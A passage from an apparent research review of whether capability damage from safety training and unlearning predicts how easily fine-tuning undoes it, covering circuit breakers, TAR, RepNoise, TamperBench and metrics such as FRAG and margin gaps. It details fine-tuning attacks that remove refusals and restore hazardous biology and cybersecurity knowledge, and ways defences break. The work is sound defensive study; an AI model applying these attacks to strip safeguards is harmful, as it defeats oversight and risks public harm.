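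Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tried to instil good conduct rather than refusals. They added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then gave all the models the same safety and instruction training. The models were tested on choices between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, a model pretrained with these documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained without them.

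Training on the documents lowered average performance on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rate of bad choices stayed about the same in every model, whatever its pretraining. When they instead fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, every model became broadly misaligned, and no type of pretraining consistently helped. The small differences in benchmark performance did not predict either result.

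### The pull of the pretraining data

How easily safety training is undone might have little to do with capability damage. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) proposes that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to what they learnt in pretraining, because pretraining uses far more data than alignment does.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learnt from a large pretraining set $D_1$ and a small alignment set $D_2$, and then gets a little unrelated data. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the resulting losses of compression on the two sets, the theorem gives, up to a constant factor,

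$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If a model is pretrained on a trillion tokens and aligned on 100 million, training it on new data would harm the alignment about 10,000 times as much as it would harm what the model learned in pretraining. The formula doesn't include the size of the alignment tax, so safety training should be about equally easy to undo in two models trained on the same amounts of data, even if it damaged one model's capabilities far more.

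One of the theorem's strong assumptions is that the model learnt all the data together, but fine-tuning comes last and recent training has more influence. The theorem also gives only a ratio, so it doesn't explain why a hundred examples can remove most of a model's refusals.

Ji and colleagues saved models at several points during fine-tuning and trained them to imitate one another. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later version imitated an earlier one than when the earlier one imitated the later, which they take as evidence that going back is easier. But the loss also depends on how predictable the imitated text is, and earlier versions may write more predictable text. Some of the differences were also very small, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

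In a second set of experiments, more relevant to durability, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster during the unsafe training and ended lower. The same happened when models were trained on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

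A model that is more confident in safe answers also gets larger gradients on unsafe ones, so its scores could fall faster even without a pull back toward its pretrained behavior. The lower final scores are harder to explain, but the safe examples may also have taught the model the task's format, which it could then reuse when trained on the unsafe examples.

If this rebound is general, more safety training would tend to both raise the alignment tax and speed up reversal. Damage could then look predictive when it isn't, because the tax and the speed of reversal would be correlated without either causing the other. But Ji and colleagues trained their models directly against what the models had just learnt, and the rebound may not occur with harmless data.

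Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity and saw no sign of it during harmless fine-tuning. Their test was fairly mild by the theory's standards, because their pretraining data was only about 140 times larger than the roughly 4 billion tokens they used for instruction and safety training. The pull back toward pretrained behavior should therefore have been much weaker than in the 10,000-to-1 example.

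### Over-refusal as a warning

Over-refusal might plausibly predict how easily safety training is reversed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity idea to single training examples. It proposes that the examples most likely to trigger reversion are those whose answers differ most from the safety-trained model's predictions. An ordinary answer to a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses is one such example. A customer's data would contain more of these examples for a model that over-refuses, and training on them could weaken its proper refusals too.

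The evidence is too thin to tell whether over-refusal goes with fragile safety training. The best evidence that it does is SafeLM, which was fragile and also over-refused. It declined to write an advertisement for nappies, and it refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because this would be culturally inappropriate. But the ordinary model refused less and also ended above 75% after harmful fine-tuning, so its lower refusal rate was not a sign of more durable safety training. SafeLM had also read six times as much pretraining text, which is a separate reason for fragility under the elasticity theory. Zhang and colleagues tested deeper refusals in Gemma and found them fragile, with no rise in over-refusal.

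A proper test would take models with similar attack success rates but different rates of over-refusal, and fine-tune them all on the same harmless data. Harmful data would be less informative, since it undoes most refusals whatever the model was like before.

### How few studies measure both

| Study | Damage measured | Reversal measured | Direction of the relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning | None after safety training | Unknown |
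| *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* | General ability | None; adversarial prompts only | Unknown |
| Liu and colleagues | General ability | None; noise and quantisation only | More damage, sturdier refusals |
| Ji and colleagues | None | Fine-tuning on opposite data | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues | General ability, over-refusal | Harmless and harmful fine-tuning | No consistent relation |
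| Tice and colleagues | General ability | Harmless and harmful fine-tuning | No clear relation |

Only the last two studies measured both capability damage and the reversal of safety training by fine-tuning, and neither was designed to relate the two. Tice and colleagues tested choices between actions rather than refusals. None of the six studies varied the strength of RLHF, so the question remains almost unstudied for RLHF.

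The projection method would allow a much cleaner experiment because it produces pairs of models that have seen the same safety data but lost different amounts of capability. A researcher could match the two models for safety and fine-tune both on the same harmless examples. If the less damaged model lost its refusals at least as quickly as the other, that would favour the elasticity theory over the shared-representation account.

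## Circuit breakers and safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

Studies of refusal training seldom measure both capability damage and how easily the training is undone, but studies of circuit breakers and of safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning often do. The defended models in these studies range from almost undamaged to barely able to write a sentence, so any strong link between damage and ease of reversal should be visible across them.

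### The circuit-breaker loss

Zou and colleagues begin with two copies of a chat model. They freeze one copy and add LoRA adapters to the other, so that training can change only the adapters. Each training step then works like this:

1. Run both copies on a batch of harmful text and compute the cosine similarity between their activations in two chosen layers.
2. Run both copies on a batch of retained text and compute the distance between their activations.
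3. Adjust the adapters to lower a weighted sum of the similarity and the distance.

In symbols, the loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}\rVert$$

where $h$ stands for the activations on harmful text, $r$ for those on retained text, and α is a constant. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. The weights on the two terms therefore go from 10 and 0 at the start to 5 and 5 at the end, so training disrupts harmful text first and protects retained text more and more as it goes on.

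The loss term for harmful text reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. Because the loss targets these activations rather than the prompts that lead to them, Zou and colleagues didn't need examples of particular jailbreaks. They did need text that triggered the harmful activations. A chat model normally refuses before producing them, so they deleted the request from some examples and trained on the harmful answer alone.

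On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The reported capability loss was very small by 2024 standards. The model's MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. Over-refusal rose more noticeably, from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from real users.

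These attacks changed the prompt, the start of the reply or the activations, but not the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same kind of model on harmful examples in five ways. Afterwards, the average attack success rate was 84.8% with circuit breakers and 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. So circuit breakers, which did almost no capability damage, were no harder to remove than the refusals they were supposed to back up, and perhaps easier. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breakers on hazardous biology.

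### Circuit breakers as a baseline for unlearning

Sondej and Yang used circuit breakers to unlearn facts, as a baseline for CIR. The baselines had lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point within the 0.1% damage limit, so Sondej and Yang retuned them and let them continue until the loss on WikiText had risen by 3%.

After the fine-tuning attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 80 times that of the best baseline on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity, even though CIR had only a thirtieth of the damage budget. Both ratios are large mainly because so little of the baselines' unlearning survived.

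On cybersecurity, circuit breakers lost their gains before any attack. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell for a while, then abruptly went back up as training on the retain set undid the earlier unlearning. Sondej and Yang also attacked the checkpoint where this accuracy was lowest, in case the run had gone on too long, but it was even less durable.

This fits the shared-representation account, but it comes from only one run. Sondej and Yang report that small changes in the settings could shift the balance between the two losses in either direction.

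They also criticise the use of cosine similarity in the loss. Training can lower the cosine by removing the original activation, but it can also leave the original in place and add a large vector in another direction. For example, changing an activation from (1, 0) to (1, 10) lowers the cosine to about 0.1 but leaves the original component untouched. In their tests, the cosine loss tended to enlarge activations and did more damage than a dot-product loss for the same amount of unlearning. Zou and colleagues had also noticed that activations often grew dramatically once the circuit breakers took effect. If much of the change is an added vector, fine-tuning may only have to cancel that vector.

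### What the unequal budgets allow one to conclude

The unequal budgets favour the baselines, so CIR's win is a stronger reason to choose it than a win at equal budgets would have been. But the unequal budgets also make the comparison nearly useless for testing whether damage predicts reversal. Training was easier to undo in the more damaged models, but those models also came from different methods than the less damaged ones.

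The paper's search for the best layers to edit is more informative, because every run in it stopped at 0.5% damage, with no retain training. When Sondej and Yang applied the circuit-breaker loss to layers 6 to 12, accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 57.2%. Adding CIR's filter to the same loss lowered it to 43.7%, and replacing the loss with their own lowered it further, to 37.4%. The amount of measured damage can't explain these differences. (Circuit breakers normally include retain training, so this is a fair test of the filter but not of the full method.)

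The tuning may also have favoured CIR. For each method in the main comparison, Sondej and Yang set the retain learning rate by hand and then tried five unlearning rates, which is few for baselines this sensitive to tuning. They had already run grid searches over CIR's layers and the number of components to remove. They developed CIR on a separate fifth of the questions, which protects against overfitting but doesn't make up for the extra tuning. They also write that they kept the run with the *highest* accuracy after the attack, but presumably they meant the lowest.

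Xiao and colleagues also found that CIR made unlearning much harder to undo, so none of this is likely to reverse the result, though the size of the advantage is much less certain.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues take a different approach with tampering attack resistance (TAR), which rehearses the attack during training. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is random mapping, which pushes the activations on forget text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. TAR then repeats the following procedure 750 times:

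1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the way, measure how far the attacked copy is from the safe behaviour the developer wants.
3. Change the *original* weights so that the same attack would leave the copy safer.
4. Apply a retain loss, so that the original model stays useful.

Tamirisa and colleagues write the objective as

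$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{TR}$ measures how unsafe the model is after the attack. Working out exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation. TAR therefore treats the attack's change to the weights as a constant, computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

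The results depended heavily on the choice of $L_{TR}$. When training maximized the attacker's loss, the model learnt to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack and fall afterwards. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximizes entropy, so that the attacked model stays as uncertain as possible about the next word. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

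The table shows results for hazardous biology on Llama-3-8B, averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. General ability is accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous ones. The last column is a new calculation from the published scores.

| Model | General ability | Hazardous accuracy | After fine-tuning | Fraction regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | – | – |
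| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Random mapping alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 79% |
| TAR, $\lambda_{TR}$ = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% | 26% |
| TAR, $\lambda_{TR}$ = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |

Making TAR stronger increased the damage and made the unlearning more durable, whereas the between-run hypothesis predicts the opposite. The full version lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But the damage isn't what makes TAR durable, since random mapping alone did more damage than the weaker version of TAR and lost most of its effect after fine-tuning.

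When TAR kept accuracy on hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general ability was also low, whereas models with other safeguards usually kept theirs. Over 1,000 steps of one attack using hazardous biology text, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the correct next word. Fine-tuning on forbidden material seems to ruin the model's general ability before the model can recover the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is then responsible for keeping the model useful. But some of the measured durability is therefore capability damage that appears only during the attack, so testing the released model would not reveal it.

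Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But a customer who left forbidden material in the training data could ruin the model by accident.

### How much the test settings matter

A safeguard that withstands one set of attacks can fail against a nearly identical set. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and RepNoise, a method that pushes activations on harmful questions towards random noise. According to the original RepNoise paper, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

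Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with the released model and the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the fine-tuning examples, which the original code always used in the same order. Across five runs, this change was enough to make the defence fail. Changing the random seed could also break TAR. Results also changed drastically with a different implementation of the same training procedure, small changes to the fine-tuning settings, or a different prompt template in the final test.

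Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the problem in TAR and traced part of it to a bug. A software library had been overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks used only data orders already used in TAR's training. With the bug fixed, TAR consistently resisted attacks of 500 steps, but results at 1,000 steps varied with the data order. Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, but now claim hundreds. They also found forbidden material in their retain data, which had let users extract hazardous knowledge through prompts alone. They cleaned the data and retrained the models.

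TAR's resistance also depends on which attacks it was trained against. An early version was not trained against attacks that fine-tune first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and these attacks raised its accuracy on hazardous topics to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the training, accuracy under attack fell to 29.7%.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe durability the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Similar ratings would help in studying whether capability damage predicts how easily safety training is undone, because the answer could change if shuffling the dataset is enough to move a model from "durable" to "easily undone".

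### Eight unlearning methods under the same attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology, all on Llama-3-8B. For each method they saved eight checkpoints and reported the one with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. They then tried six attacks on the weights or activations, and fine-tuning was usually the most effective.

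In the table, ability lost is the drop in a weighted average of scores on MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval (a collection of exam questions), using Che and colleagues' weights. The original model answered 70% of the hazardous questions correctly. Ability lost and fraction regained were calculated for this report from Che and colleagues' scores.

| Method | Ability lost (points) | Hazardous accuracy | After the strongest attack | Fraction regained |
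| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAR | 38 | 28% | 36% | 19% |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 25% | 67% | 93% |
| RMU | 6 | 26% | 57% | 70% |
| RepNoise | 6 | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 5 | 32% | 64% | 84% |
| Erasure of language memory | 3 | 24% | 71% | 102% |
| Circuit breakers | 1 | 26% | 66% | 91% |
| PullBack and proJect | under 1 | 31% | 64% | 85% |

The TAR and gradient difference models were equally damaged, and both struggled to write fluent text, but the TAR model regained a fifth of the lost knowledge and the gradient difference model regained nearly all of it. The circuit breaker model lost only about one point of ability and regained 91% of the lost knowledge. Spearman's correlation between ability lost and fraction regained is between about −0.2 and −0.4, depending on how one ranks methods that nearly tie, and is close to zero without TAR.

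Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy on hazardous questions by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance unremarkable, given how poor the model had become.

Choosing the best-balanced checkpoint discards the most damaged version of each method, which may hide a relationship between damage and reversal. Che and colleagues released 64 models, covering eight methods at eight strengths each, so anyone could plot damage against fraction regained within each method. That would test the between-run hypothesis much better than the table does.

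### Refusals in TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran a similar comparison for refusals. They tested 21 models with nine attacks and, for nearly every pair of model and attack, searched through 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result that cost the model no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. This rule excludes attacks that "succeed" by producing a willing but useless model. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT grader, which gives harmful answers a score from 0 to 1. (Here a higher score means a more harmful model.)

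Every model, including the five with added defences, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The next table lists ability and harm for defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The MT-Bench rows come from Tamirisa and colleagues and the MMLU-Pro rows from Hossain and colleagues. CRL extends circuit breakers by training the model to cluster its representations of harmful prompts. CTRL trains on rewritten, more predictable answers, and T-Vaccine trains the model to withstand disturbances in selected layers.

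| Defence | Ability without and with it | Harm after fine-tuning or other tampering | Same measure without the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | MT-Bench 8.1, 8.0 | 84.8% attack success | 72.5% |
| TAR | MT-Bench 8.1, 6.3 | 63.9% attack success | 72.5% |
| CRL | MMLU-Pro about 45%, 45% | 0.87 at worst | 0.88 |
| TAR | MMLU-Pro about 45%, 18% | 0.76 at worst | 0.88 |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | MMLU-Pro 38–46%, 7–9% | at least 0.70 on average | about 0.85 |

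Refusals were as easy to undo in the almost undamaged models as in undefended ones. With TAR, refusals were somewhat more durable, but capabilities were much more damaged. CTRL and T-Vaccine damaged capabilities even more, and most of the harmful behaviour still came back. Neither low nor high capability damage therefore identifies the durable models.

Damage can also lower the harm score directly, because the score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is. Hossain and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters had a lower harm score after tampering than one with 8 billion (0.76 against 0.84), although the two refused about equally often, because the smaller model's harmful answers were of lower quality. Worse answers don't fully explain TAR's advantage, since the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10%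 for the undefended model.

In some cases the damage had little to do with the safeguard. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the data used for CTRL but without its rewriting, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 3%, lower than with the full method. The training data or settings apparently caused the drop. A damage score can't distinguish this kind of loss from damage that the safeguard itself requires.

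One experiment does favour the hypothesis. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, on three models. They chose settings only for low harm after a weak attack, in which at most 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The chosen settings generally made refusals more durable against that attack, and in five of six cases they also damaged general ability less than the default settings did. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

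When a developer adjusts a single defence against a mild attack, the settings that damage capabilities less may well also be more durable. However, the default settings came from papers that used other models and data, and a poor fit could make a defence both more damaging and easier to undo. Against full-strength fine-tuning, adjusting the settings made almost no difference, and every version scored at least 0.82.

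## Damage as an early warning, compared with other predictors

When Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a mild attack, the more durable settings usually also did less damage. That tendency alone isn't enough for a developer who wants to use damage as a warning. The warning must either rank interventions by how easily fine-tuning will undo them or flag the ones that won't last, before anyone fine-tunes the model. It must work on methods that weren't used to develop it, because nobody knows how durable those are. It must also take fewer resources than the fine-tuning test it replaces.

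### What a weak alarm is worth

Suppose a developer has 100 interventions, and fine-tuning would reverse 80 of them. An alarm based on damage would flag 60 of those 80, but also 10 of the 20 that fine-tuning would not reverse.

| | Reversible | Durable | Total | Share reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

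The alarm flags three quarters of the reversible interventions, but a flag only raises the probability that an intervention is reversible from 80% to 86%. Two thirds of the unflagged interventions are also reversible, so a developer who decides a model is safe to release because the alarm didn't go off will usually be wrong.

The alarm flags 75% of reversible interventions and 50% of durable ones, a ratio of only 1.5. A flag therefore raises the odds of reversal from 4:1 to 6:1, while the absence of a flag lowers them from 4:1 to 2:1. Out of 80 reversible and 20 durable interventions, the alarm leaves 20 reversible and 10 durable ones unflagged. If it still left 10 durable interventions unflagged, it could miss only about one of the 80 reversible ones before the risk of reversal among unflagged models rose above 10%.

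A base rate this high is realistic. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the strongest attack restored at least 70% of the lost knowledge for seven of eight unlearning methods. Predicting reversal every time, without measuring anything, would have been correct for those seven.

### Where damage misleads

The best-supported threshold so far is the 0.1% rise in retain loss from the CIR runs, which is small enough that ordinary noise can hide it. KL divergence, which Sondej and colleagues prefer, is less noisy, but retain training can lower both measures without making the unlearning more durable.

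That becomes a bigger problem once developers aim for a good score. A developer who has to keep KL divergence on Wikipedia text below some limit can add Wikipedia text to the retain set. Even an honest developer who picks the run with the least measured damage out of fifty will tend to pick one whose damage is in areas the test doesn't cover.

Severe damage is also an ambiguous sign of how easily training can be undone. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, treat damage and reversibility as separate axes, which gives four combinations. When they made models with 6 and 7 billion parameters unlearn a long series of datasets, some collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. Fine-tuning fully restored some of the collapsed models but not others. Part of their explanation is that small changes near a model's output can ruin its test scores while leaving its internal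 features intact.

Xu and colleagues measure changes inside a model directly, for example by comparing the principal components of its activations before and after unlearning. These measures could serve as an early warning, but Xu and colleagues judge whether a model is reversible by fine-tuning it, so testing the warning would require choosing a cut-off for the measures before fine-tuning.

For refusals, using damage as a warning can give the wrong prediction. *HARC* (2026) describes a defence that changes only a small set of directions inside Llama-3.1-8B, which preserves capability and avoids over-refusal. About 160 harmful examples undid it, roughly as few as for ordinary refusal training, while circuit breakers partly resisted until about 400. The paper attributes both the low damage and the fragility to the small number of directions changed, since an attacker only has to disturb those.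 A third method, RepBend, was never undone, but only because the model refused nearly everything to begin with.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports another case that a warning based on capability damage would miss. Its safety-trained models kept at least 95% of their original usefulness, but fine-tuning on 400 conversations undid the safety training, even when all the conversations were harmless.

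A simpler predictor for refusals is how reliably the model refuses before fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned small chat models on harmless data until they overfitted, and found that the models with stronger initial refusals still refused more afterwards. It compared only final levels, among very few models, so it doesn't show that the stronger models lost a smaller fraction of their refusals. Still, any more elaborate predictor should have to outperform initial refusal strength.

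### How far the weights moved

Another candidate is the distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

According to Chen and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that unlearning lasts longer when it moves a model's weights further from their starting point. This is plausible because a fine-tuning attacker might then have to move the weights further to restore the knowledge. The distance also takes very little compute to measure, since it requires only the weights from before and after unlearning.

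The distance an edit moves a model's weights does not reliably predict how durable the edit is, because random noise can also move them far. Adding independent noise of typical size σ to n weights moves the model a distance of about σ√n. Qwen2.5-14B has roughly ten billion feed-forward weights, so noise of only 0.004 per weight moves it about 400. The pruning method FRP moved the same model 443. Judged by distance alone, the two edits should be about equally durable, but the noise had removed hardly any hazardous knowledge to begin with.

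Distance also fails to distinguish between methods that do remove knowledge. Chen and colleagues paired FRP models with selectively pruned models at distances within about 3% of each other. In one pair, with distances of 120 and 123, the selectively pruned model regained 0.144 in extraction strength and the FRP model only 0.049.

### FRAG: which weights moved

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). It is based on their argument that fine-tuning hardly changes a weight whose input is close to zero on the attacker's text, so an unlearning edit to that weight should survive.

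To find these weights, they run the original model on 128 forget passages and 128 retain passages and record the typical activity of each input, $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$. Each weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input j to output i, then gets a forget score and a retain score:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, then

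$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

where each cosine treats the values for all the weights as one long vector. The first cosine is high when the largest changes fall on weights that matter mostly for forget text. The second is high when they fall on weights that matter mostly for retain text. Multiplying the whole update by ten would change neither.

In an invented example, a model has two weights, each of size 1. The first weight's input has activity 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second weight's input has activity 1 on forget text and 4 on retain text. If we ignore ε, F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4).

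| Weights changed by 1 | Distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.94 |
| Second only | 1.00 | 0.062 | 0.998 | −0.94 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

The indiscriminate edit has the greatest distance but a FRAG of zero. The subtraction also matters in real models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the first cosine alone was about 0.38 for random noise and 0.22 for FRP, so noise would have looked more durable. After subtraction, FRP scored higher, at 0.092 compared with 0.004 for noise.

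Noise still scored about twice as high as RMU (0.0039 against 0.0019). FRAG describes where an edit lies, but an edit in a promising place may have removed nothing, so a developer would have to check separately that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Damage, distance and FRAG on the same models

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG and distance on 30 TOFU models, covering five methods, three forget sets and two model sizes. They excluded collapsed models and attacked the rest by fine-tuning them on the forgotten and retained authors together. The table gives Spearman correlations with regain. The bottom row, newly calculated from their published scores, uses each model's loss of utility relative to a model never trained on the forgotten authors.

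| Predictor | All 30 models | 24 models, without FRP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRAG | −0.78 | −0.74 |
| Distance | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| Utility lost | −0.50 | −0.16 |

Proponents of FRAG and distance expect negative correlations, because high values of either are supposed to indicate durability. The correlations in the bottom row are also negative, whereas they would be positive if damage predicted reversal. They are negative mainly because FRP did a lot of damage and regained little, while RMU did little damage and regained a lot. The averages for seven methods show a similar pattern. Without FRP, damage is almost useless for predicting regain under this attack.

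The FRAG correlations need checking, however, because the scores that Chen and colleagues published for individual models don't reproduce them. A recalculation at 1B matches their figure for distance, −0.56. For FRAG, it gives between −0.60 and −0.70, depending on how one breaks ties between rounded scores, but they report −0.92. Without FRP, it gives between −0.21 and −0.42, compared with their −0.85. The published correlations may come from a different version of the score, but until somebody explains the gap, FRAG's lead over distance is uncertain.

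Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks dense methods, such as NPO and RMU, only coarsely. These methods change almost every weight slightly, and their scores are tiny compared with those of pruning methods. When 3B models unlearned two authors, FRAG ranked the three dense methods tested in the wrong order. RMU had the highest FRAG but regained the most (0.646), and NPO had the lowest but regained the least (0.068). FRAG is therefore least informative for the methods most developers use.

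The choice of formula may also make the result look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues tried five ways of scoring a weight's importance on the same fifteen 1B models, and the correlations ranged from +0.57 to −0.92. They kept activity, which gave the best correlation. They had sensible reasons to prefer it, including that it needs no backpropagation, but the formula that does best on one set of models will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

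FRAG's clearest advantage is speed. On one graphics card, it takes 25 seconds for a 1B model, compared with about 30 minutes for the shortest fine-tuning attack in the paper. For a 14B model, it takes about four minutes, compared with more than an hour. But it requires the original weights and a clear split between forget and retain text. Chen and colleagues tested it only on unlearning, and it isn't obvious what the forget and retain sets should be for RLHF, which changes much besides refusals.

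### The margin of the forbidden answer

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, examine the model's predictions instead of its weights. For the next word y of a forbidden answer, they define the margin as

$$m = \log p(y) - \log \max_{v \ne y} p(v)$$

If the model gives the correct word a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong word 40%, the margin is log 0.5, or −0.69. The gap is the average margin over the forget set, measured at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, minus the same average for a model that never trained on that set. A positive gap means the forbidden answer is still more likely, relative to the alternatives, than it would be if the model had never seen it.

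The gap was positive in 41 of 42 combinations of unlearning method and model size. The exception was a collapsed GradDiff model. Yin and colleagues argue that many methods, including NPO, stop lowering a word's probability once it becomes unlikely, while retain training keeps raising it. Their remedy, margin calibration, adds a penalty that lowers the margin until it reaches the level of the model that never saw the answers.

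They then fine-tuned the models on 20 forgotten examples and measured how closely the answers to other forgotten questions matched the originals. The Spearman correlation between the gap and this score was 0.91 at 1B, 0.89 at 3B and 0.78 at 8B.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the data include both each ordinary model and its margin-calibrated version. The ordinary models have positive gaps and recover a lot, while the calibrated ones mostly have negative gaps and recover little. Two equal groups that don't overlap on either measure give a correlation of about 0.75 even if the measures are unrelated within each group, so the 8B result could come almost entirely from the difference between the groups. The correlation among the ordinary models alone would be a better guide, since a developer would be choosing among models like those.

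The outcome is also the final level after the attack rather than the amount regained. A model with a smaller margin before the attack already retains less knowledge, and it may end lower for that reason alone.

The signal was weaker on news articles. Eleven of the 13 ordinary models had margins close to that of the model that had never seen the articles. The other two, UNDIAL and PDU (which treats unlearning as constrained optimisation), had clearly larger margins. After fine-tuning, UNDIAL had the highest recovery of all 13 and PDU the lowest, so a large margin did not reliably predict reversal on these articles.

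Damage would not have given an early warning with these methods. At 1B, all 14 ordinary models scored within two percentage points of the original model's 48.0% on MMLU, and the attack recovered forgotten answers from every one. Margin calibration lowered average utility from 0.27 to 0.11 on a common scale but made the models harder to reverse. Part of this result is due to collapse, since the calibrated RMU model had a utility of zero.

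Computing the margin takes only one pass through the forget set. Training a model that never saw the forget set takes a lot of compute, but a developer who only wants to rank several versions of one model can skip this step, because subtracting the same number from every margin doesn't change their order.

### Paths between models

Mode connectivity concerns the route between two sets of weights. On the straight path

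$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

each value of t gives a blended model. If the blends perform about as well as the two endpoints, the endpoints are connected. If performance gets worse in between, there is a barrier. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, apply this to pairs of unlearned models, where a good path keeps retain loss low and forget loss high. They also use curved paths, which require extra training.

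The largest barrier was 10.3 for forget sets that are easy to unlearn and 18.5 for hard ones. But the ordinary forget set scored 18.1, so the measure hardly separated it from the hard ones. Difficulty here also means how hard the material is to remove, which may not match how easily it comes back.

The paper's evidence on reversal is more indirect. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, an average of several models along a path between two NPO models kept its unlearning better than an ordinary NPO model did. This suggests a way to make unlearning more durable, but it doesn't show that barrier size predicts durability across methods.

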